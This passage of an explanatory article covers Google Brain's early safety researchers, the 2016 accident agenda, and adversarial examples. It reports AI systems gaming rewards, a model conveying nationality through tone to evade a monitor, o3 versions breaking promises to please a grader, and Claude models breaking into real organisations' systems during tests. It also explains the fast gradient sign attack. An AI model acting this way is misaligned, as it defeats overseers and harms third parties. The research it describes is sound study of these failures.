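# Google Brain's early leaders in AI safety, robustness and interpretability

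## Google Brain, its four safety researchers and where they went

Google Brain was Google's deep learning research group from 2011 to 2023. Jeff Dean, a Google engineer who later led the group, started it with his colleague Greg Corrado and the Stanford professor Andrew Ng inside Google X, the company's laboratory for speculative projects. In its best-known early result, from 2012, the team trained a network on 10 million images from YouTube videos and found that part of it had learned to respond to cats, although nobody had labeled the images that contained one. The group later released TensorFlow (2015), free software for building and training such networks, and its researchers were among the inventors of the transformer (2017), the design behind today's chatbots. Brain and DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, had separate management until Google merged them in April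 2023.

Most of Google Brain's work had little to do with safety, but four of its researchers did early work that the field still draws on. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah co-wrote a 2016 agenda on accidents in machine learning. Ian Goodfellow studied adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model get them wrong. Been Kim and Olah took different approaches to interpretability, the study of how to make a model's workings or decisions understandable to people.

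### What a neural network is

A neural network is a program of many adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns an input into an output. In an image classifier the input is a list of pixel values and the output is a list of probabilities, one for each possible label ("cat", "dog" and so on). Between the two lie layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers coming into it by its weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes on the result, in many networks after replacing any negative result with zero. For a unit with two inputs this is

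$$a = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b).$$

The value $a$ is the unit's activation for that input. With inputs 2 and 1, weights 0.5 and −1, and a constant of 0.2, the activation is 0.2. If the second weight were −2, the sum would be −0.8 and the activation would be zero. A layer of 500 units has 500 activations for every input, which researchers treat as a vector in a 500-dimensional space. Much interpretability research is about what the directions in that space represent.

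Training starts from random weights and adjusts them on examples to reduce the value of a loss function, which measures how wrong the network's outputs are. A common loss for a classifier is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. If a picture shows a cat and the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. If the probability is 0.1, the loss is about 2.30.

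To reduce the loss, the training program computes a gradient, the direction in which a small change of the weights raises the loss fastest, and takes a small step the opposite way:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $L$ for the loss on a batch of examples and $\eta$ for the step size. The program repeats this many thousands of times.

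The same calculus works with the weights held fixed. Goodfellow built some of his adversarial examples by calculating which small change to the pixels would raise the loss fastest. Kim's method is based on calculating which small change to a layer's activations would raise the score for a label.

A loss function is only a stand-in for what the designers want. In a podcast interview for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, Amodei discussed this using the term "objective function", the measure by which people judge whether a system is doing its job (Conn, 2016, *Transcript*). He gave examples: the objective might be the share of words a speech recogniser gets wrong, or the share of games a program wins at the board game Go. If the designers write down the wrong objective, training will still push the system towards it.

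### Four careers

| Researcher | At Google Brain | Afterwards | Latest known post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | 2015–2016 | OpenAI, 2016–2020; co-founded Anthropic, 2021 | Chief executive of Anthropic |
| Chris Olah | 2015–2018 | OpenAI, 2018–2020; co-founded Anthropic, 2021 | Interpretability research lead at Anthropic |
| Ian Goodfellow | From the end of his doctorate (2014–15) to March 2016; March 2017 to 2019 | OpenAI, 2016–2017; Apple, 2019–2022; DeepMind from 2022 | Google DeepMind until 2025 |
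| Been Kim | Probably 2017, to April 2023 | Google DeepMind, through the merger | Senior staff research scientist at Google DeepMind (December 2025) |

Amodei spent less than eleven months at Brain and published the agenda in that time. He left Baidu, the Chinese search company, in October 2015, and by the end of August 2016 Conn was introducing him as having "recently moved" to OpenAI, then a new research laboratory. At OpenAI he led a safety team and rose to vice president of research.

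Olah arrived as an intern in 2015 and later became a research scientist, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Fortune* profile, *Who is Chris Olah?* (2026). He had no university degree. After dropping out, he began doing machine learning research on his own and eventually got the internship, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that has interviewed him at length.

Goodfellow's path is the most complicated, because he worked at Google three times. He joined Brain after his doctorate in Montreal, went to OpenAI in March 2016, came back a year later and left again in 2019 to direct machine learning in Apple's Special Projects Group. He joined DeepMind in 2022 and was still there when he gave an interview for *Spotlight on our Alumni*, a page that the Quebec AI institute Mila published in April 2025. According to biographical summaries, he left Google later that year, but they cite no source,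 so that date is the least well supported in the table apart from Kim's arrival.

Kim finished her doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2015. Her Google Research staff profile, *Been Kim*, is long out of date and still describes her as "a research scientist at Brain". Neither the profile nor her homepage, which lists her current position, gives the year she started there. Her earliest publication with Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg, who ran visualisation research at Brain, dates from 2017. This suggests she had joined by then but doesn't confirm it, since people also write papers with other companies' staff.

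The four were almost certainly never at Brain together. Amodei and Goodfellow overlapped there only from late 2015 to March 2016, and nothing suggests that Kim arrived that early. The dates suggest that Amodei, Olah and Goodfellow were colleagues for a few months over the winter of 2015–16, and that Olah, Goodfellow and probably Kim were colleagues from 2017 until Olah left in 2018. Only Olah stayed continuously through both periods. The co-authorships fit this timeline, as Amodei wrote with Olah in 2016 and Kim wrote with Goodfellow in 2018.

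### What each of them led

These four were leaders in different and mostly informal senses. No public source shows that Brain had a safety department covering the whole organization, or that any of them headed one.

Amodei led by writing a research agenda. He told Conn that he had read through the existing literature and found work on ways machine learning can go wrong scattered across subfields that had little contact with one another. He said he decided that the field needed a review and a research programme in one place. He called Olah his main co-author. The other contributors came from Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, so even this was a collaboration between institutions rather than a Brain team's work. Amodei managed large groups later, at OpenAI and Anthropic.

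Olah's case is similar. He was an intern and then a research scientist at Brain, where he became increasingly known for visualising what networks had learned. He helped create DeepDream, a set of hallucinatory pictures that came out of this work and briefly made it famous. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the first interpretability team Olah led was OpenAI's, from 2018 to 2020.

Of the four, only Goodfellow claims to have run a team inside Brain. In the interview with Mila he said that he "led the Google Brain Red Team studying adversarial machine learning". In computer security, a red team attacks its own side's systems to find weak points before an enemy does. He did not give the team's dates or size. He also mentioned privacy and security work with Nicolas Papernot, Kunal Talwar, Úlfar Erlingsson and Martín Abadi, including some of the first publications on training neural networks with differential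 privacy (a mathematical limit on how much a trained model can reveal about any one person's data). He did not say whether these collaborators belonged to the Red Team, and "team" could mean anything from a formal unit with a budget to a few people with a shared interest.

Kim led by founding a line of research. Her method TCAV, which measures how much a concept chosen by a person influences a model's classification, led to follow-ups, several of them her own. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, presented TCAV in his keynote at the company's 2019 developer conference. Kim has also been influential outside Google, serving as general chair of ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences, in 2024. None of this required her to manage a department, and neither her own page nor Google's old profile of her mentions one.

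A separate ethics team, led by Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, was the closest thing this part of Google had to a standing unit on the harms of AI. It worked on bias and the social harms of language models. Gebru left in December 2020 in a dispute over a paper, though accounts differ on whether she resigned or Google fired her. Google fired Mitchell two months later. Samy Bengio, a senior Brain researcher and Gebru's manager, resigned in spring 2021.

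### Why they left

Amodei told Conn how he came to care about safety. He had worked on speech recognisers that did very well on unaccented American speech with a clean background but terribly on accents or noise. Then, at Google, a photo classifier labelled people of colour as gorillas, an offensive result that nobody at the company had intended. He was also growing interested in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by acting and collecting rewards, just as engineers were beginning to connect such systems to physical equipment like the power controls of data centres. He had read Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warned about machines far more intelligent than people, and found their work thought-provoking, but he wanted to start from the kinds of systems that already existed.

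All this explains the agenda but not the change of employer. Amodei's reasons for leaving Google remain unclear. Quiroz-Gutierrez gives a plausible explanation for Olah's move in 2018, writing that Olah's research attracted OpenAI's attention and that OpenAI let him work on interpretability full-time. This is the reporter's explanation, not a statement by Olah.

According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Amodei, Olah and several colleagues who went on to found Anthropic left OpenAI in 2020 over concerns about AI safety. Other accounts put more weight on Amodei and his sister Daniela's falling-out with OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. These explanations are compatible, since people who disagree about safety at an AI company usually end up disagreeing about who should run it. The group continued to build large models at Anthropic. The company's early description of its purpose, quoted by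 80,000 Hours, was to "co-develop the latest safety techniques alongside scaling", where scaling means making models more capable by making them bigger.

Olah has acknowledged a drawback of that choice. At the Vatican presentation of Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI in May 2026, he described the pressures on AI companies to stay profitable and keep up with rivals. He said that however sincere their intentions, "we will always be influenced by those incentives", and he asked churches, scholars and governments to watch over the industry from outside.

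Goodfellow said he returned from OpenAI to Brain in 2017 because his collaborators were at Google. He has been less explicit about why he then left for Apple, though he told Mila that he liked the atmosphere there, where everyone was working on one confidential project and wanted it to succeed. He left Apple in 2022 in protest at its plan to bring staff back to the office. He had been worrying about climate change for years when DeepMind researchers published a paper on controlling nuclear fusion reactors with reinforcement learning, and he joined DeepMind shortly after learning of it. He had helped found adversarial machine learning, but he returned to Google that year mainly to work on other things. Most of his work on the fusion project was writing code that solves differential equations, to simulate the plasma inside a reactor. He also did some research on the factual accuracy of language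 models.

Kim has no departure to explain. Her employer reorganised around her.

### The merger of April 2023

On 20 April 2023 Pichai announced that Brain and DeepMind would become one unit, Google DeepMind, with DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis as chief executive. In a memo to staff that day, Hassabis wrote that a "single, focused unit" would bring the two groups' researchers together with Google's computing power, work faster and simplify decisions (Google DeepMind, 2023). Zoubin Ghahramani, one of Brain's leaders, joined the research leadership and would report to DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu, who would also chair a new scientific board overseeing the unit's research.

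Alba and Love (2023), in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, described the merger as Google's latest attempt not to fall behind. OpenAI had released ChatGPT five months earlier, using the transformer that Google's own researchers had invented. Dean became Google's chief scientist, nominally a promotion, with a direct line to Pichai. But two people familiar with the matter told the reporters that he was moving out of management and would no longer oversee large teams. The leadership of the merged unit therefore came mostly from DeepMind.

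It is harder to establish what happened to Brain's safety and interpretability researchers. Hassabis's memo includes the phrase "safely and responsibly" but names no safety or interpretability team from before or after the merger. Alba and Love report that Google Research, the larger division to which Brain had belonged, continued under James Manyika and kept the work on responsible AI, privacy and security. So the Brain team moved to Google DeepMind, while some related work on the harms of AI stayed in Google Research. No published list shows which researchers were in each group after the merger.

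Of the four researchers, only Kim was still at Brain when it merged with DeepMind. Amodei and Olah were at Anthropic, and Goodfellow had joined DeepMind the year before. Kim had already worked with Hassabis and others at DeepMind on how AlphaZero, their self-taught chess program, acquired concepts that human players use. In 2023 she also co-wrote a paper with several DeepMind researchers on testing models for extreme risks. Her case shows that one interpretability researcher continued under the new management, but it is too little evidence to infer what happened to a whole group.

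### The change of August 2026

The arrangement lasted a little over three years. On 5 August 2026, Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis was giving up the post of chief executive to become chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and the development of Gemini, Google's main family of models. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Kavukcuoglu reports to Pichai as a senior vice president and does not have the title of chief executive, which brings the laboratory closer to being an ordinary division of Google.

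Hassabis told staff that he believed artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at all tasks, was close, and that he would spend more time on Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Nolan reported that Google's next flagship model was months late at the time and that the company had recently lost Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic.

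Dean left Google altogether on the same day, after 27 years. He founded Discovery Loop with three colleagues: Sanjay Ghemawat, with whom he had worked for more than two decades; Oriol Vinyals, whose DeepMind team Goodfellow had joined in 2022; and Quoc Le, whom Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) identifies as a co-founder of Google Brain. The company aims to automate research and is a public benefit corporation, which means its charter commits it to a public purpose as well as to profit. GeekWire's *The startup idea that convinced a UW computer science legend to leave* describes a system that would propose experiments, run them, evaluate the results and repeat the process thousands of times. Google is an investor and will supply computing power for at least the first year. Dean told the *New York Times* that outside a public company, the founders could make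 decisions that were not purely in the company's financial interest.

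## Accidents in machine learning: "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) sets out five ways in which machine learning systems can do harm by accident and suggests experiments on each. Amodei worked on this agenda during his months at Google Brain. He and Olah contributed equally to the paper. Dan Mané was also at Brain, while Jacob Steinhardt was at Stanford, Paul Christiano at Berkeley and John Schulman at OpenAI. The six authors thanked Goodfellow for helpful discussions.

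"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" defines an accident as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design". In an accident, the designers have a task in mind, perhaps only loosely, and the system they build for it does something harmful that they did not expect. The definition excludes misuse, which the paper calls "abuse", such as a criminal training a program to break into websites. It also excludes attacks on a legitimate system, such as tricking a face recogniser. Goodfellow's adversarial examples mostly fall into this last category.

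In 2016 much of the public argument about AI safety concerned machines far more intelligent than people. Andrew Ng, who had helped start Google Brain and was by then at Baidu, compared this worry to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Olah (2016) announced the paper on Google's research blog in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, writing that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative" and that researchers needed to ground their concerns in real machine learning. The complaint was mainly about imprecision, since an engineer cannot test an argument about a superintelligent machine with the wrong goal but can count how many vases a simulated robot breaks. Olah described the paper's five problems as minor at the time but said they would matter more in future systems.

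### The wrong objective

The paper illustrates all five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot and groups them by cause. Two of them, negative side effects and reward hacking, come from giving the system the wrong objective.

Suppose the robot's reward depends only on getting a box across the room. If a vase stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because breaking it doesn't lower the reward. The designer can add a penalty for breaking vases, but the robot could also damage electrical sockets, walls and much else in an office, and nobody can list it all. One remedy Amodei and colleagues proposed is an impact regularizer, a general penalty for changing the environment.

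Here is an illustration with invented numbers. The robot earns 10 by a short route that breaks the vase and 9 by going round. The designer subtracts λ times the damage, where the damage is 1 if the vase breaks and 0 otherwise:

$$\text{score} = \text{task reward} - \lambda \times \text{damage}.$$

With λ = 0.5, the short route scores 9.5, so the robot still breaks the vase. With λ = 2, the short route scores 8, so the robot goes around it. The robot's choice changes at λ = 1, and the designer can safely set λ much higher than that.

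This works only because someone has already decided that a broken vase counts as damage. The regularizer was supposed to make such decisions unnecessary. If it instead penalises every change equally, moving the box is penalised too. The short route then scores 10 − 2λ, going round scores 9 − λ, and standing still scores 0, so if λ is above 9, the robot's best choice is to do nothing. The penalty also covers changes that people make. If a colleague moves a chair to where she wants it, the robot can gain λ by putting it back.

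To address this difficulty, Amodei and colleagues suggested comparing the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still, so that the robot wouldn't be penalised for the colleague's chair. But standing still isn't always a safe baseline, for instance when the robot is carrying something heavy. The comparison depends too on how the designer describes the room, since a spinning fan could count as a constant feature or as something that never stops changing. They also considered penalising the robot's potential influence, but noticed that a robot might then break the vase to remove the option of breaking it later.

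Reward hacking means finding a solution that scores well but defeats the purpose of the task. The robot can close its eyes if it is rewarded for seeing no messes, or make more messes if it is rewarded for each one it cleans up. In one of several real cases, researchers used an evolutionary algorithm to design a timekeeping circuit and got a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer.

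One proposed remedy is the trip wire. Designers deliberately leave in a weakness that the system could exploit but shouldn't, and shut the system down if it does. Amodei and colleagues acknowledged that a trip wire only reveals cheating, and that a sufficiently capable system might recognise the trap and cheat somewhere else.

### Costly checks and faults in learning

Scalable oversight is the problem of getting a system to behave well when its designers know what they want but can't practically check for it often. The cleaning robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep phones, and it could get this right by asking everyone in the office about every object. But Amodei told the risk researcher Seth Baum, who interviewed him for Conn's podcast, that with a robot like that he might as well clean the house himself. The paper's main remedy is semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which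 the system sees its true reward on only a small share of its attempts and learns to predict the rest from signs that are easier to check, such as visible dirt. As a first experiment, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests revealing the reward on a random 10% of attempts at a simple control task, to see whether the system still learns nearly as fast as when it sees every reward.

The remaining problems can arise even when the objective is right. A system that learns by trial and error may try something dangerous, such as putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. This is the problem of safe exploration. Programmers can rule out particular disasters, for instance by making a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground, but only if they foresee them. A more general remedy is to let the system experiment freely only where it could recover from even its worst mistake, as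 a drone could if it were flying high enough.

Distributional shift is a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it receives in use. A robot that learned to clean factory floors might use the same harsh chemicals in an office. This is dangerous because machine learning systems are often as confident on unfamiliar data as on familiar data. Amodei told Baum that this was part of what went wrong with the Google photo classifier that mislabelled people of colour. Much of its training data showed white people, and it should have detected that the input was new.

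One remedy is to reweight the training data. If $p_0(x)$ is how common an input is in training and $p^*(x)$ is how common it is in use, the designer multiplies the weight of each training example by

$$\frac{p^*(x)}{p_0(x)}.$$

If accented speakers make up 5% of the recordings and 20% of the users, each of their recordings counts four times as much. This weighting doesn't help speakers who are missing from the training data. It also assumes that the right output for a given input is the same in training and in use. Amodei and colleagues warned that nobody can test this assumption, so the system might fail without anyone noticing.

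### Would this help with far more capable systems?

The paper was well received. Amodei told Baum that even Oren Etzioni, a vocal sceptic about long-term AI risk, had said in the press that these were "the right people asking the right questions". On the other side of that debate, Krakovna (2016), in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, called the paper a milestone and said its problems were relevant to both near-term and long-term safety. She was not a neutral reviewer, since she had given detailed feedback on the paper and her organisation, the Future of Life Institute, had helped fund Christiano.

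Praise from both camps could also mean that the paper avoided what they disagreed about. The main objection is that these are near-term engineering problems, and solving them may not address the risks of far more capable systems. A robot that closes its eyes is easy to catch, but a system that understood its designers, knew when they were watching and could plan around them might fail in ways that experiments on cleaning robots would not reveal.

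Amodei and colleagues argued that researchers can discuss accidents productively without extreme scenarios, which tend to make the discussion less precise. They expected the same basic problems to become more important as systems grew more powerful. They admitted that the risk of larger accidents was harder to gauge, but thought this was a reason to look for general principles instead of patching each failure as it came up.

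Amodei also said in the interview that when he tried to work out what Bostrom was describing, it looked like the paper's own problems in a system more powerful than people. He was glad somebody was thinking about the extreme cases, and called his disagreement "more tactical". He wanted problems that researchers could test, so that they could use each result to decide what to try next.

This is a good reason to start with small problems, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Powerful systems could fail in the same ways as weak ones and still defeat remedies that worked on the weak ones, as "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" concedes about trip wires. Later work on scalable oversight and reward hacking gives some evidence on this.

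### Learning from human preferences

Amodei had promised to follow the agenda with experiments, and the best-known one appeared a year later. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained systems without giving them a reward function at all. A person watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and picked the one that looked closer to the desired behaviour. A neural network learned to predict a reward $\hat r$ that would explain these choices. Its estimate of the probability that the person would prefer clip 1 to clip 2 was

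$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{\hat r_1}}{e^{\hat r_1} + e^{\hat r_2}},$$

where $\hat r_1$ and $\hat r_2$ are the total predicted rewards over each clip. The system then practised against the predicted reward while the person went on comparing new clips.

This is very close to the semi-supervised learning that the 2016 paper had proposed, and people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the systems did. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. On Atari games, the researchers used about 5,500 comparisons, with mixed results.

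The method, which came out of the agenda's work on scalable oversight, later became a standard part of training chatbots. It did not eliminate reward hacking. In one of OpenAI's experiments, a simulated robot hand meant to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Chatbots that learn from human ratings can similarly learn to tell people what they want to hear.

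### Reward hacking in language models

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, addressed multi-step reward hacking, in which an early action sets up a later payoff. Goodfellow, by then at Google DeepMind, was a co-author. Most attempts to fix reward hacking depend on somebody noticing the bad behaviour and changing the reward. The group wanted a method that would work even when nobody noticed.

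Ordinary reinforcement learning picks the action $a$ in situation $s$ that gives the highest total of present and expected future rewards. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", drops the future rewards and adds an overseer's judgement of how useful the action looks for the rest of the task:

$$\text{ordinary: } \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\,(\text{future rewards}) \Big] \qquad \text{MONA: } \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + r^{A}(s,a) \Big].$$

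Here $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. The system can still learn long plans, but only ones whose individual steps make sense to the overseer in advance.

In the first experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for writing correct tests, whether or not they were thorough, and then for passing them. Suppose that easy and thorough tests both earn 1, and that the code then earns 1 on the easy tests and 0.6 on the thorough ones. Ordinary training uses the total reward, which is 2 for easy tests and 1.6 for thorough ones, so it pushes the model towards easy tests. MONA trains the test-writing step only on the reward for the tests, which is 1 either way, so nothing pushes the model to cheat. In the actual experiment, the model learned to write trivial tests under ordinary training and got high scores for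 bad code. With MONA its measured scores were lower, but its code did better on a separate set of good tests.

The second experiment used made-up loan applications in which the applicant's nationality always predicted the right answer, while the sign of their cash flow did so only 70% of the time. The model had to rewrite each application without the nationality and then decide from the rewritten text, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone, making the same finances sound worse for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Under MONA, changing the nationality made no difference to the decisions, and the model scored about as well as it could without that information. MONA also stopped a system in a simple grid world from blocking a camera to collect its reward twice.

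These were small tests built to bring out the problem. In the programming experiment, the researchers had to tell Gemini to be a bad programmer so that it had something to learn. MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as writing code that simply contains the expected answers. It also limits a system to steps its overseer understands, so the system will miss brilliant moves that the overseer can't follow. When the researchers based approval on what happened after the action instead of on the overseer's judgement, the cheating in the loan task came back. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time.

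Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, came closer to addressing the objection about capable systems. They asked whether language models learn to pursue the approval of the grader, the automated process that scores their outputs in training, instead of what their developers want. The two goals look the same as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

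To separate them, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty, and the other set swapped the two preferences. The researchers used training because a capable model might recognise a test if it read the same claims in its instructions. They gave the grader and the leadership opposing preferences because a model might otherwise infer that everyone else liked whatever the grader liked.

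They then gave the model a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run with no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

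The gap also widened on a second test of honesty. On harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, leadership and an invented European law, though the increase was weak on some kinds of task. The researchers had checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it mostly identified that party. These figures come from versions in one training run that OpenAI never released, so we can't infer from them how often released models behave like this.

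Still, this is much of what critics of near-term work feared: a system that behaves well because of what it has learned about its examiners. The usual remedy for a bad objective is to train on more cases where cheating and good behaviour lead to different results, but a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward could pass all of them. The 2016 category has therefore remained more useful than the remedies. Measuring the problem also required the kind of experiment that Amodei had argued for.

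### Were the 2026 test incidents accidents?

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during security tests. The company later found a fourth case. The tests asked the models to break into a fictional target, and the instructions stated that there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet.

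Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, since the models had repeatedly written that everything around them was simulated. In September it withdrew that reading in a longer assessment, concluding that the models had explained away strong evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their task recklessly. The most worrying case involved Claude Mythos 5. When researchers reran parts of it with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. These findings are Anthropic's account of its own models, and the company has agreed to an independent investigation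 by the evaluator METR.

By the 2016 definition these were accidents, because nobody at Anthropic intended to attack those organisations and no outsider was misusing the models. Like the paper's cleaning robot that knocks over a vase, the models pursued a narrow goal and damaged things that the exercise hadn't mentioned. But the term fits them less well than it fits the robot, because people had asked the models to carry out attacks and only the targets were wrong. Calling the attacks accidents also makes it tempting to stop at the configuration mistake, as Anthropic's first account more or less did. The paper also sorts accidents by where the design went wrong, which Anthropic couldn't establish in this case because it searched its training for a root cause of the biased reasoning and did not find a definitive one.

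### From research problems to proposed law

In its assessment, Anthropic also admits that its testing before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe, and gives the difficulty of building good tests as one reason to slow AI development. In September, Amodei (2026) also argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that work on the risks can keep up. In 2016 he and his co-authors had mentioned policy only as a related topic outside the paper's scope.

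On 30 November, Amodei (2026) turned this into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and would place outside evaluators inside AI companies with access like that of employees. It would also limit how fast AI systems could build their own successors, perhaps by requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one, and would let the government block risky training. Amodei cites the 2016 paper as his early work on AI's risks, and he still believes that those risks depend on how people build and govern the technology. He opposes a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead.

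The obvious difficulty is Amodei's position as head of the leading company. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with the September essay that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A binding law would partly address this concern, although Amodei would still have written the first draft. He acknowledges that being ahead gives Anthropic more influence over its rivals' safety practices but also speeds up the whole field.

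Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the proposals have had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Their prospects may improve in January, when the Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that the party's leaders want an AI bill but may face resistance from the White House.

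## Adversarial examples and the search for robust models

The 2016 agenda on accidents set aside deliberate attacks on working systems, which were Goodfellow's subject. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. Random noise, such as the speckle in a photo taken in bad light, also alters an image, but an attacker works out which change will mislead the model. Distributional shift involves no attacker either, and it arises only with data that differ from the training data, whereas an adversarial example can start from a picture typical of the training set.

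### Two discoveries in 2013

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term. Goodfellow, then at the University of Montreal, was one of the seven authors. They took an image $x$ that a network classified correctly, picked a wrong label $l$, and searched for the smallest change $r$ that would make the network $f$ give that label:

$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l.$$

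The researchers found such a change for every image they tried. In one set of pictures, a network labelled everything an ostrich after changes that people could hardly see. Random noise did much less damage. A classifier still got about half of a set of handwritten digits right under noise so heavy that people could hardly read them, but it got none right after adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large.

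The changes also transferred between models. Examples made against one small digit-recognition network fooled a smaller one 20% of the time, while somewhat larger random noise never fooled it. An attacker might therefore not need access to the target model.

In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a September 2013 conference paper that they posted online in 2017, Biggio, Corona and colleagues had independently used gradients to alter inputs so that they got past several common kinds of classifier. They came from computer security, where people had long tried to beat spam filters. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* describes their simplest demonstration, in which altering an obvious handwritten 3 made a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, classify it as a 7. Goodfellow's 2014 paper doesn't cite this work, but his 2016 paper with Alexey Kurakin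 and Samy Bengio cites it alongside Szegedy's. Szegedy's group deserves credit for the term "adversarial examples" and for showing how faint the changes could be in deep networks, but not for the basic idea.

### Why many tiny changes add up

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear. One early guess had been that the networks are too nonlinear, with odd pockets of wrong answers among the right ones.

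A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. Suppose an attacker can change each input by at most ε. The most damaging choice is to raise every input that has a positive weight and lower every input that has a negative one, so that all the changes push the total the same way. If there are $n$ inputs and the average size of a weight is $m$, the total moves by

$$\varepsilon \times m \times n.$$

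In a model with 1,000 inputs and an average weight size of 0.1, changing each input by 0.01 moves the output by 0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 1, although each input contributes only 0.001 on average. If the model uses the logistic function to turn its output into a probability, moving the output from −0.5 to 0.5 raises the probability from 38% to 62%, which is enough to change the answer.

Random changes mostly cancel out. If every weight has size 0.1 and a coin toss decides whether each input goes up or down, the output typically moves by only about 0.03. The difference between an attacker's effect and a random one widens as inputs are added, because the attacker's effect on the output grows with the number of inputs, $n$, while the random effect grows with $\sqrt{n}$. A 224-by-224-pixel colour photo has about 150,000 inputs.

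Neural networks aren't linear, but engineers build them largely from linear pieces because these are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that an attacker could therefore treat the loss as a straight line near the image and take one step uphill. They called this the fast gradient sign method:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $x'$ the altered one, $y$ the correct label, $\theta$ the network's weights, which stay fixed, and $J$ the loss. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ measures how fast the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter. The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry, +1 or −1, and ε sets the size of the change. If the gradient for three pixels is 0.8, −0.02 and 0.3, and ε is 0.01, the method brightens the first and third pixels by 0.01 and darkens the second by 0.01. This takes a single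 gradient calculation, whereas the 2013 method needed a long search.

In the paper's best-known picture, the network GoogLeNet classifies a panda as a gibbon after each pixel value is changed by 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. For handwritten digits, the researchers used a much larger change of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. People can see this change but can still read the digits easily. A simple one-layer classifier got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong. A deeper network got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

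The linear account would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between models, since models trained on the same task learn similar weights and so are vulnerable to changes in similar directions. When the deep network and the one-layer classifier both misclassified an altered digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the deep network and a less linear kind of model. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that linearity did not explain every shared mistake.

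### Adversarial training

The method was cheap enough to use during training. Goodfellow and colleagues made altered copies of the training images, kept the correct labels, and trained the network on both:

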